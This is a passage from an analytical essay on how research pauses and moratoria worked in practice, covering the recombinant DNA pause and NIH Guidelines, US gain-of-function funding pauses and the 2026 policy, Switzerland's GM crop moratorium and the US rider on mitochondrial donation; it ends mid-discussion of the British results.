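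Critics have also attacked the test's design. The historian Susan Wright, Grist reports, charges that scientists planned the risk tests for their political effect. At a planning meeting, they decided to use weakened bacteria instead of known pathogens, although one participant admitted that pathogens made more sense scientifically. Wright also says that some animals developed tumours, and that no major journal published the disturbing results. Her claim about the journals is hard to accept in full, because the team published its hamster tumour tests in *Science*. The criticism of the design is more serious. A test with weakened K-12, the host that the Guidelines required for such work, can reassure people about that host but provides much less evidence about other bacteria.

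The polyoma results came too late to explain the first relaxation of the rules, which took effect in January 1979. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 was more important. According to Talbot, experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Much of the evidence was already old. Fredrickson admitted in his history that the molecular biologists who wrote the Guidelines had not consulted enough specialists in infection, who knew better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

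Scientists could therefore have learned a good deal during the pause without doing any of the deferred experiments. They could have asked an expert on gut infections about K-12 in 1974. Fredrickson's word "hobbled" fairly describes the polyoma test, but the evidence that did most to change the rules depended on consulting the right experts.

Experience in the lower tiers added to this. Talbot reported that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. The Guidelines required researchers to report accidents and serious illnesses, so the lack of reported harm was some evidence of safety.

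That record doesn't show whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) concluded that they would probably have helped somewhat, although the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Grace also gives the example of a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month. Halving the chance of escape is valuable if the organism causes stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, it delays the disaster by only about a month.

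### Who followed the rules, and why

The National Library of Medicine and Grace both report that scientists universally observed the 1974 pause. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, so these reports mean only that no breach is known. Full compliance is still plausible, because the field was small, the committee that asked for the pause included many of the field's leaders, and researchers had plenty of other work besides the two deferred types of experiment. A secret experiment would also have done little for a scientist's career, because publishing it would have revealed the breach.

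The pause also lasted only seven months, and goodwill was enough to sustain it for that long. By spring 1976, a year after Asilomar, the conference's voluntary recommendations "were losing their hold on the scientists", according to Fredrickson's history. This was one of his reasons for issuing the Guidelines before the NIH had finished an environmental impact statement, even though he knew the agency might be accused of breaking the law.

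Scientists had a strong reason to obey the Guidelines, because the NIH and the National Science Foundation supplied most of the funding for this research and anyone who broke the rules could lose a grant. *Gene Envy* (1977), a Harvard Crimson review of a book on the controversy, reported that Stanford's biochemists held about $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects, and Harvard researchers about $529,000. The newspaper gave these figures as evidence that scientists had too much at stake to put the public interest first.

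Researchers still breached the rules. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a plasmid called pBR322 while trying to copy the rat insulin gene. The rules required an EK2 system for rat DNA. The advisory committee had approved pBR322, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The public found out that September, when the journalist Nicholas Wade reported the breach in *Science*.

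The UCSF breach was probably not dangerous, since the NIH certified the same plasmid a few months later. But it shows a weakness of detailed graduated rules, which people can break by starting work before the paperwork is finished. It also shows that the NIH's system depended on researchers to report themselves, as a journalist rather than an inspector made the case public.

A more serious breach came in 1980, when Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy. An NIH committee found that Cline had violated both the Guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served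 three terms on the advisory committee, called them "rather harsh" in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The funding rules allowed the NIH to penalise a researcher for work done abroad, but they did not prevent Cline from treating the patients.

Private companies were outside this system. The original Guidelines bound only NIH-supported research, though other federal agencies soon adopted them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Congress considered at least a dozen bills to regulate the research but passed none. In January 1980 the NIH added a section that let companies comply voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 had registered their safety committees. Several also asked to exceed the 10-litre limit, including to produce human insulin and growth hormone. These cases show that some companies wanted official approval, but not what share of all companies followed the rules.

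### Two and a half years without a revision

The Guidelines needed changing within six months, by Fredrickson's account, but the first full revision took effect two and a half years after they were issued. The NIH had promised to review them at least once a year but had not said who could propose a change, how the public would comment or who would decide.

Fredrickson left this out because he feared that the formal procedures of a regulatory agency would make it harder to keep up with the science. But the omission itself made it harder. Opponents of the research focused on whether the NIH was following proper procedure, and with no agreed procedure, every proposal became a dispute about process as well as safety. Walters suggests that the proposals may have looked like violations of a code that nobody was supposed to change.

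The revision took nearly two years. The advisory committee began work in January 1977 and published a draft that September. A public hearing followed in December, then further meetings of experts, a second draft in July 1978 and another hearing in September. Talbot reports that the NIH sent the second draft to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The revised Guidelines, published in December 1978, lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the safest kinds.

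They also set out a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, and the NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee would discuss it in public and vote, and a named official would make and publish the decision. Under this procedure, the NIH revised the rules about every three months until August 1982, mostly by exempting more experiments or reducing the precautions. Individual researchers had had a known way to use evidence to move their work to a lower tier since 1976, and the new procedure provided a similar way to relax the rules as a whole.

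Walters concluded that this lack of a clear process for revising the rules may have been the main problem between 1976 and 1978, more than how strict the rules originally were. He estimated that Asilomar and the advisory committee had delayed research by two or three years at most, and thought that what people knew at the time at least partly justified the caution.

The estimate is an informed judgement by someone who had helped to run the system, not a measurement. No country offers a good comparison, because other industrial countries seem to have relaxed their rules at about the same time. Still, what scientists achieved while the Guidelines were frozen gives the estimate some support. In 1977 researchers reported bacteria that made somatostatin, a human hormone, and by early 1979 others had done the same with human insulin. The rules clearly did not stop the field, but they may have hindered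 research more in areas such as animal viruses, where the required laboratories barely existed.

The revised Guidelines worked well as rules to follow the pause, because they drew on what people had learned and they lasted. In 1980 and 1981, some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar wanted to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee, which later began reviewing human gene therapy. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, judged the whole arrangement a success that had lasted four decades.

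### The critics' case

Some of the scientists involved thought the pause was a mistake. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. At Asilomar, Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement. Recombinant DNA turned out to have no unique hazards, which supports their view of the size of the danger but does not settle whether the pause was wise in 1974. Walters argues that scientists then had no firm basis for estimating the harm. This is true of the molecular biologists who signed the letter, but less clearly true of the infection specialists they had not consulted.

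Other critics thought the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of recombinant DNA in weapons, though one working group still warned about military uses and recommended an international treaty to ban them. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that participants had considered only the hazards of experiments they wanted to do and had ignored commercial uses and possible misuse.

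Excluding subjects such as eugenics and germ warfare probably made agreement easier. Even without them, the organisers doubted until the end that the meeting would reach any consensus. But human gene therapy still came before the advisory committee less than ten years later. Grace also notes that a similar process failed for stem-cell research, where the main disagreements were not scientific. The method seems to suit disputes about laboratory safety better than disputes about what a technology should be used for.

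The guest list was also narrow. Walters, who admired the conference, acknowledged this and called the meeting "semi-private". Most participants were scientists, many of whom wanted to resume their own experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff made the related objection that the NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the research. The NIH did have a conflict of interest, but its funding of the research also made the rules enforceable.

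The NIH partly accepted these criticisms. Its advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists, and added two non-scientists in 1976. The 1978 revision enlarged it to 25 and reserved at least six places for people who knew about subjects such as law, ethics, public attitudes and the environment. Every university's safety committee also had to include at least two people from outside the institution. Fredrickson at first had reservations about adding more non-scientists to the national committee, but later supported the change because it reduced political tension.

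### Cambridge's moratorium

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already gone further. In 1976 its council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 recombinant DNA research at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council defined its ban by the NIH's tiers, so P1 and P2 experiments could continue.

The council also appointed a review board of local residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker, a physician and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and reported in January 1977. It recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with a few extra restrictions, and the council adopted the report in February.

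It was clearer how the Cambridge ban would end than how the 1974 pause would. The ban had a time limit, a named board with one question to answer, and a council that could act on the answer. The board had to decide whether the existing evidence and the proposed precautions were good enough for the people who lived near the laboratories. The council had not asked it to discover anything new about the hazards, and it did not. Because the board could answer its question from testimony as well as from experiments, a short ban on the higher tiers lost little of the information it needed.

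In Cambridge, a board of people with no stake in the research examined the scientists' rules for months and chose to keep them with few changes. But the city also made the NIH Guidelines mandatory within its limits, where they had previously had no legal force over research without federal funding. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also made them mandatory, as did the states of New York and Maryland. Fredrickson worried that local laws would divide the country into many conflicting systems.

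## What happened when funding for risky virus research was paused?

Genetic engineering had one general pause, and the rules that followed lasted for decades. Research on dangerous viruses has been paused three times since 2012, and the review systems that came after the first two pauses each lasted only until the next pause.

The dispute is over *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists alter a virus or other microbe to give it a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Supporters think these experiments can show which natural viruses might start a pandemic, and so help scientists prepare vaccines and drugs. Opponents fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

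All three pauses ran far longer than planned:

| Start | Who had to stop | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Influenza researchers who had agreed to | 60 days | About a year |
| October 2014 | Federally funded projects likely to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | 12 months | 38 months |
| May 2025 | Federally funded projects on any microbe or toxin that met a broad definition | At least until a new policy, due in 120 days | 19 months so far, and still in force in early December 2026 |

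### From a voluntary pause to a funding pause

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) recounts the debate over whether journals should publish the results and whether anyone should have allowed the work at all. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such experiments until January 2013. The US government published new policies a month later for research on certain pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

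The U.S. government paused funding in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and other dangerous agents. The accidents were unrelated to the H5N1 experiments, but according to *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a set of answers from the Department of Health and Human Services, they made officials reconsider whether the benefits of some experiments justified the risks. This was reasonable, because an accident with anthrax is evidence of how often trained people make mistakes, whatever they are working on.

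The government required researchers working under its contracts to stop work in progress, but only asked those with existing grants to stop. Computer models, work on isolated genes and most influenza surveillance could continue.

Sources disagree on how many projects the pause affected. The Congressional Research Service counts 18, of which seven later received exemptions. Francis Collins, who directed NIH at the time, later gave the figures as 21 and 10. The counts may differ because they date from different times. HHS described the 18 as an initial list of projects that "might" be covered and warned that the number could change. Both counts leave 11 projects without an exemption. Officials exempted a large share of the projects, 39% or 48% depending on the count, even though exempted work had to be "urgently necessary".

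### What officials learned during the pause

The government planned to use the pause to assess the risks and benefits and then write a policy. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that officials had dismissed 11 of the panel's 23 members by email in July 2014, and that two of those dismissed said they had received no warning.

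NIH commissioned the risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which finished it in 2016. The firm mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It did not predict how often accidents would infect laboratory workers, because too little was known about human error in laboratories. This was a serious gap, since accidents were the reason for the pause.

The advisory board drew on the assessment and concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. It defined that subset by the virus an experiment was likely to produce.

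Much of the board's advice entered the next policy, called P3CO, which is short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. P3CO adopted the board's two-part definition. An experiment needed special review if scientists could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was both:

- likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people
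- likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death.

P3CO left out the board's suggestion that the government look for ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it. Because P3CO was a system for reviewing proposals, it also did not address the lack of knowledge about laboratory accidents.

Officials could have learned all of this without a pause, because Gryphon worked from existing studies, interviews and models. The pause did keep the risk down during the assessment, but half of its 38 months came after the board had reported. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS took until December to turn it into a working system. NIH lifted the pause only after that, as The Verge reported in *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The pause could not end until a policy was adopted, so slow drafting prolonged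 it even though nobody was waiting for new evidence.

### How definitions decided who had to comply

The 2014 pause covered work that "reasonably may be anticipated" to enhance one of the three viruses, so deciding whether an experiment fell under it meant predicting its results. NIH wrote to ask the scientists in charge of the 18 projects to judge whether the pause applied. It then discussed the details with them, and the funding agency decided unclear cases one at a time.

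The best-known dispute concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a US organisation that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on an NIH grant. Critics argue that both the pause and P3CO should have covered the project. NIH maintains that the project did not meet the criteria of either. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know says in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an informal committee of NIH scientists considered the proposal in 2016, discussed whether the work needed closer scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and let it through.

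The group opposes this kind of research and reads the emails as an advocate. Still, the dispute shows why nobody can give a compliance rate for the pause, since the two sides disagreed about who was covered. A scientist who honestly expected no increase in danger could carry on without breaking any rule, even if another expert would have predicted one. The agency that decided whether the pause applied had also chosen to fund the work.

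Like the pause, P3CO relied on forecasts of what an experiment would produce. It extended to any pathogen, but making a pathogen more dangerous was no longer enough for an experiment to be covered. An experiment that made a mild influenza virus spread more easily could fall under the pause but not P3CO if the resulting virus was unlikely to cause serious illness.

### Four reviews under P3CO

Under P3CO, an HHS committee reviewed a project only after the project had passed ordinary scientific review and the funding agency had referred it. The committee considered, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. It then advised the agency, which made the final decision.

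The committee reviewed four projects in all, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the HHS office for emergency preparedness. Two were influenza projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost funding for these experiments in the 2014 pause. The committee found both acceptable with changes, and NIH's infectious disease institute released the funds in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. NIH referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024, and the committee judged both unacceptable as proposed. The institute funded the safer parts of the 2019 project but no part of the 2024 one.

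Other accounts describe a more lenient committee. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2022 that the committee had approved all three projects reviewed by then, though it noted that the third had switched to safer methods. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that the committee had let almost all the experiments proceed without changes. ASPR's record contradicts Reason's claim, since the committee asked for changes to two projects and rejected the riskiest parts of the others.

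Four is still a small number for a system that lasted about seven years. It might mean that P3CO was well targeted. The advisory board had said that only a small subset of experiments needed special review, and P3CO's two-part test was strict. Some scientists may also have redesigned or dropped risky projects to avoid a review, which would have reduced risk without adding to the count.

The same number might mean that NIH rarely used the system. Two of the four projects were already known from the 2014 pause, so the agency identified only two new ones between 2018 and 2024. NIH had an interest in its projects going ahead, and it decided which ones the committee would see.

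The public record doesn't show how well the P3CO review worked. The Congressional Research Service found no data on how many scientists had withdrawn a project after referral, and HHS does not publish details of the proposals it turned down. The fact that it turned some down suggests that the committee was willing to reject proposals. Any weakness in P3CO was probably at the earlier stage, when NIH chose which proposals to refer. To find out, an independent reviewer would have had to check a sample of the proposals that NIH did not refer.

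Later rule-makers learned little about risk from P3CO because it produced only four cases, and outsiders could read the details of only some of them.

### A new policy that never took effect

Covid-19 exposed a different problem with P3CO by showing that a virus can do enormous damage without killing a high proportion of the people it infects. In 2022 the advisory board drafted a proposal to review work on a wider range of pathogens, including some with low fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The board delivered its final advice in March 2023, and the White House used it in a new policy in May 2024.

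The 2024 policy combined P3CO with separate rules for research that could help someone make a weapon. It covered more experiments than before but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for stricter controls, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Funding agencies would still decide which experiments needed the stricter review.

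This policy drew on more experience than any before it, and universities had a year to prepare for its start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. It also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in some foreign countries and a suspension of such research in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days after the order. In June, NIH told scientists to check their existing projects for such research.

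The science office missed its deadline of early September 2025. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order. In the meantime, scientists could not be sure which rules applied to work that was not suspended. The Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

The 2025 pause was also much broader than the one in 2014, which covered three viruses that spread through the air and could cause pandemics. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the 2025 pause suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. A drug-resistant strain would be a serious danger, so it makes sense to review some of this work, but the rule was meant to prevent laboratory-made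 pandemics, and tuberculosis is unlikely to cause one.

### How the 2026 policy works

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) combines a permanent funding ban with review for less clear cases. It has four categories:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent board's review finds that it falls outside the ban |
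| Research involving countries, institutions or people "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and the institution's oversight |

Research counts as dangerous if it is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and aims at, achieves or carries a "substantial risk" of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome falls into the second category. Purely computational work is exempt from the gain-of-function ban.

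A scientist whose project might fall into either of the first two categories must analyse its risks and benefits with a committee at the scientist's institution. They prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous if an agency wants to fund the project. The independent board, a single body for the whole government, then has 90 days to make a recommendation. The limit is 30 days in an emergency or for work critical to national security.

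The P3CO committee could approve an experiment that created a more dangerous pathogen if the benefits were large enough, but the new board has to make sure that a project does not involve dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists' main chance to argue for the benefits comes earlier, when officials decide whether work counts as dangerous and may weigh the value of a potential drug or vaccine. In an emergency, scientists can get a faster review, but the policy has no exemption like the one in 2014.

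Enforcement is stricter too. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls into these categories, and the board may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. P3CO lacked this kind of check. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind every year, although the ban covers only federal funding.

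### Arguments over the new policy

HHS argues in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with one clear standard. HHS also expects an impartial board to restore public trust, and says it does not intend to impede basic research.

The claim of clarity is doubtful because the policy relies on the difference between a "substantial risk" of an outcome and a potential for it, but does not say how large a risk is substantial. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said she thought its purpose was to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases. Vague rules with heavy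 penalties could have that effect even if nobody intended it, because a cautious university will avoid any research that the rules might restrict.

ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, argues that the banned categories are so broad that the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). That would reduce accidents, but it would not satisfy people who think some experiments do not justify even a small chance of a pandemic. The policy cites no new risk assessment to justify replacing case-by-case review with a ban.

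The board only partly answers the old complaint that NIH judged its own projects. Funding agencies set the board up, and the scientist, the institution and the agency still screen each project before the board sees it. HHS plans to protect the board's independence by running it through a federally funded research centre. The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is a bill that would create a review board by law. That would make the board harder to abolish, which matters because a single order stopped the 2024 policy a day before it was due to start.

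### Whether suspended research has resumed

The 2025 suspension ends only when the board exists and agencies have published guidance on how to apply the policy. The board was due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which fall in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH committed to the earlier deadline and confirmed that the flagged projects would stay paused until its own requirements were ready.

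In early December 2026, ASPR still listed no reviews under the policy and promised details of the board "at a later date". No agency appears to have published its guidance, and none of the suspended projects is known to have resumed. When the suspension ends, NIH will process the projects under the new policy. To restart, each will need either a finding that it is not dangerous or a new design.

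## What happens when a temporary ban has to be renewed?

The 2014 and 2025 pauses on virus research were to last until officials finished a policy, so every delay in drafting prolonged them. A ban with an expiry date instead ends unless lawmakers renew it. Two such bans have run long enough to show what lawmakers do when the date arrives. One is Switzerland's moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops. The other is a clause in the US federal budget that blocks mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment meant to spare children an inherited disease.

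### Six end dates for one ban

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on GM crops and farm animals. It bars officials from approving any GM plant, seed or animal for use in farming, gardening or forestry. Laboratory work, field trials and imports of approved GM food and animal feed remain legal. *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), a report by the science committee of parliament's lower house, describes the ban's content as unchanged since 2005. Parliament has extended the ban five times, most recently to the end of 2030, which will bring its total length to 25 years.

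| Decision | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, November 2005 | November 2010 | Voters backed food from farming without genetic engineering |
| March 2010 | November 2013 | Research results were not ready |
| Votes in September and December 2012 | End of 2017 | Supporters saw no gain for Swiss farming and a risk to its reputation |
| Government proposal of June 2016, later adopted | End of 2021 | Time to write rules on separate growing zones and consumer choice |
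| March 2022 | End of 2025 | No political agreement on permanent rules |
| June 2025 | End of 2030 | Time to decide how to treat new breeding techniques |

Switzerland's reasons for extending its ban on GM crops changed over time. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, presented the first extension as a way to gain time for scientific work. By 2015, according to *Legal bases and requirements*, a page by the federal environment office (BAFU), the government wanted time to work out how to protect GM-free farming and consumers' freedom of choice, and where GM crops might grow. In 2021 the Council said there was still no political consensus for lifting the ban and adopting workable rules.

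When Parliament extended the moratorium in 2022, it told the government to draft, by mid-2024, a risk-based approval system for some plants made with new techniques. The government postponed the draft to mid-2025 and then to early 2026, partly to study the European Union's plans. The science committee therefore proposed extending the moratorium by two more years. The government argued for five, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported. Nobody in the upper house voted against it, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025).

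### The research that the ban was waiting for

In 2005 the government asked the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, for a national programme on the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. This became National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59). The moratorium exempted field trials, so researchers could grow GM plants outdoors while farmers could not.

Waiting for the results of the Swiss research programme on GM plants meant extending the moratorium at least once. The results were supposed to inform the decision due before the moratorium ran out in 2010 (Benteli, Rohrer and Zumofen, *Nationalen Forschungsprogramms 59*, 2025). But the foundation launched the first 27 projects only in 2007 and planned for the programme to run until 2011 (ISAAA, *Swiss Research Program on Benefits and Risks of GM Plants Launched*, 2007).

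By its end, the programme had spent about 12 million Swiss francs on 30 projects. Eleven of them studied the environmental risks of GM wheat, maize and strawberries, and TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists* reports that none found an identifiable harm to beneficial organisms. The researchers concluded that GM plants posed little danger to health or the environment, and that those then available offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit, though plants with more suitable properties might.

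Opponents of GM crops called the report biased. Informationsdienst Gentechnik's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012) criticised the programme for relying on industry data and not evaluating long-term risks. The criticism about long-term risks is stronger, since the programme acknowledged that gap on its own website. NRP 59 therefore supports the claim that its studies found no harm better than the claim, common in later accounts, that GM plants carry no risk.

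Parliament had extended the moratorium in 2010 expressly to have these findings before it decided again. In the Amtliches Bulletin (2012), the official record of debates, a speaker complains that the committee in charge dealt with the renewal on 15 August 2012, as part of a large package on farm policy, before the researchers presented their results on 28 August.

The committee had acted 13 days before the evidence was available, but both houses had access to it when they voted. The lower house voted that September to extend the ban by four years, and the upper house followed on 12 December.

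One can defend those votes with the programme's own findings. If GM crops would bring Swiss farmers almost no benefit, banning them costs very little, and the 2024 committee report still found no visible effect of the moratorium on the Swiss economy. But if the benefit is that small, the ban is also less necessary, because few farmers would have planted the crops anyway.

In the Swiss case, learning during the ban did little to change the later rule. NRP 59 was a serious attempt, with public money and access to the fields, to answer the question the ban had left open, but the text of the ban stayed the same. Even the less contentious findings seem to have had little effect. Several NRP 59 projects studied whether GM and conventional crops could grow near each other in Switzerland's hilly, small-scale landscape. Yet when the ban was extended to 2025, the government got four more years to clarify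 questions about the same issue, according to VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*.

### Reasons that do not depend on safety

Many supporters of the moratorium would have kept it even if they had accepted every finding of NRP 59. Swiss food costs more than most imports, so a reputation for natural production is worth money to farmers whether or not GM crops are dangerous. In 2002, three years before the ban, the president of the Swiss Farmers' Union called consumers' trust farming's most important capital and said that its strategy of selling on quality was incompatible with genetic engineering for the time being. SAG, a campaign group against GM crops, welcomed the 2012 vote on the same grounds in its press release *Ständerat spricht sich für die Verlängerung des Gentechmoratoriums aus* (2012).

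Defenders of a ban argue that it protects consumers' choice to eat food without GM ingredients, even though it takes another option away. That choice depends on keeping GM and non-GM crops apart in the field, at the mill and on the lorry. Where farms are small and close together, separation can be expensive, and the cost may fall on farmers who did not want GM crops. Graduated rules could deal with this through labels, minimum distances or separate zones. The government proposed zones in 2016, so it evidently thought they could work, but in 2021 it reported that there was still no agreement on rules.

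VLOG, a German association for GM-free food, cites a survey in which 79% of Swiss respondents supported extending the moratorium and 73% rejected GM crops. The seed companies Syngenta and Bayer fund the platform behind the survey, so the platform had no reason to exaggerate opposition to their products.

Business groups objected that the ban was driving research and investment away. The United States and Canada told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that they considered the 2021 extension protectionist. Supporters defend the ban as good for marketing, which makes that accusation hard to dismiss, but importers may still sell approved GM food and feed in Switzerland.

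None of these arguments is unreasonable, but research on soil organisms could not have answered them. The politicians who commissioned NRP 59 also never said what they would do if its findings on safety were reassuring.

### What changed the debate instead

Pressure for new rules came from CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists published in 2012, after NRP 59's research had ended. It lets breeders alter a plant's own genes at a chosen point, often without adding DNA from another species. The Swiss government decided that plants edited this way were legally GM organisms, so the moratorium covered them too.

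The European Union adopted graduated rules for these plants in June 2026. Schuller (2026) describes the two tiers in *Gentech*. Plants in the first tier, called NGT-1, have a limited number of changes of a kind that conventional breeding could also have produced. Farmers may treat them like any other crop if the variety is in a public database and the seed bag has a label. NGT-2 plants, which have larger or more complex changes, need a risk assessment and an authorisation.

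The Swiss draft law is narrower. It would cover only plants that contain no foreign genetic material and offer what the government calls "added value for agriculture, the environment, or consumers", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Switzerland Considers Gene Editing Authorization to Boost Crops*. The industry association scienceindustries says in *New breeding methods* (2026) that the draft's conditions would make the new methods unusable in practice. The association represents seed and chemical companies and would object to many conditions, but the benefit test does differ from the EU's first tier, which excludes some traits, such as making substances that kill insects, but does not require a plant to offer any benefit. The draft would not cover older GM crops, which contain genes from other species. The government proposed special growing areas for GM crops in 2016, four years after NRP 59 reported,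 but the moratorium has stayed in force.

The EU rules also make the Swiss ban harder to enforce. Switzerland has never approved a GM plant for commercial growing, and officials could easily enforce this as long as a laboratory test could identify GM plants. ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), a comment by a plant-breeding professor who favours the EU approach, points out that nobody can tell from a finished plant whether an edit or a natural mutation caused a given change. A Swiss member of parliament who opposes GM food has demanded tests and comprehensive checks on imports. If Studer is right, such checks would have to rely on documents, the best of which would be the EU's database and seed labels, but processed food made from NGT-1 plants will carry no label.

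### Two procedures for mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the small structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. British doctors use a form of mitochondrial donation called *pronuclear transfer*. They take the parents' nuclear DNA out of a fertilised egg and put it into a donor's fertilised egg whose own nuclear DNA they have removed. The child gets about 99.9% of its DNA from its parents, and its mitochondria mostly from the donor. The treatment counts as a heritable change because a daughter can pass those mitochondria on to her own children.

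Britain legalised the treatment in 2015 with two levels of permission. A clinic needs a licence from the fertility regulator, the HFEA, and an HFEA committee must approve each patient. The committee approves only patients who have no other suitable option, and had approved 35 by July 2025. This system can equally be described as a very narrow tier or a ban with individual exemptions, and it has no expiry date.

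The United States did the opposite in the same year. An American clinic must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before trying such a treatment on patients. Congress put a clause in the agency's budget that forbids it to spend money on receiving applications for research that intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo with a heritable genetic change, and that bars any such application from taking effect. The clause does not mention mitochondria or make the treatment a crime, but it removes the only legal route to a clinical trial.

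A budget clause lasts as long as the budget, normally a year. This one nearly lapsed in 2019, when a subcommittee of the House of Representatives left it out. The full committee put it back two weeks later, after a brief meeting and with support from both parties, according to *What Rider?* in Biopolitical Times, which comes from a group that campaigns against heritable genetic modification. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that the clause is Section 734 of the House bill for the 2027 budget.

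### Eight children in Britain

The Newcastle team that runs the British programme published its results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (2025) reports that 22 women had begun or completed pronuclear transfer and that eight children had been born healthy. Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment* adds that the four girls and four boys include identical twins, and that none shows signs of mitochondrial disease.

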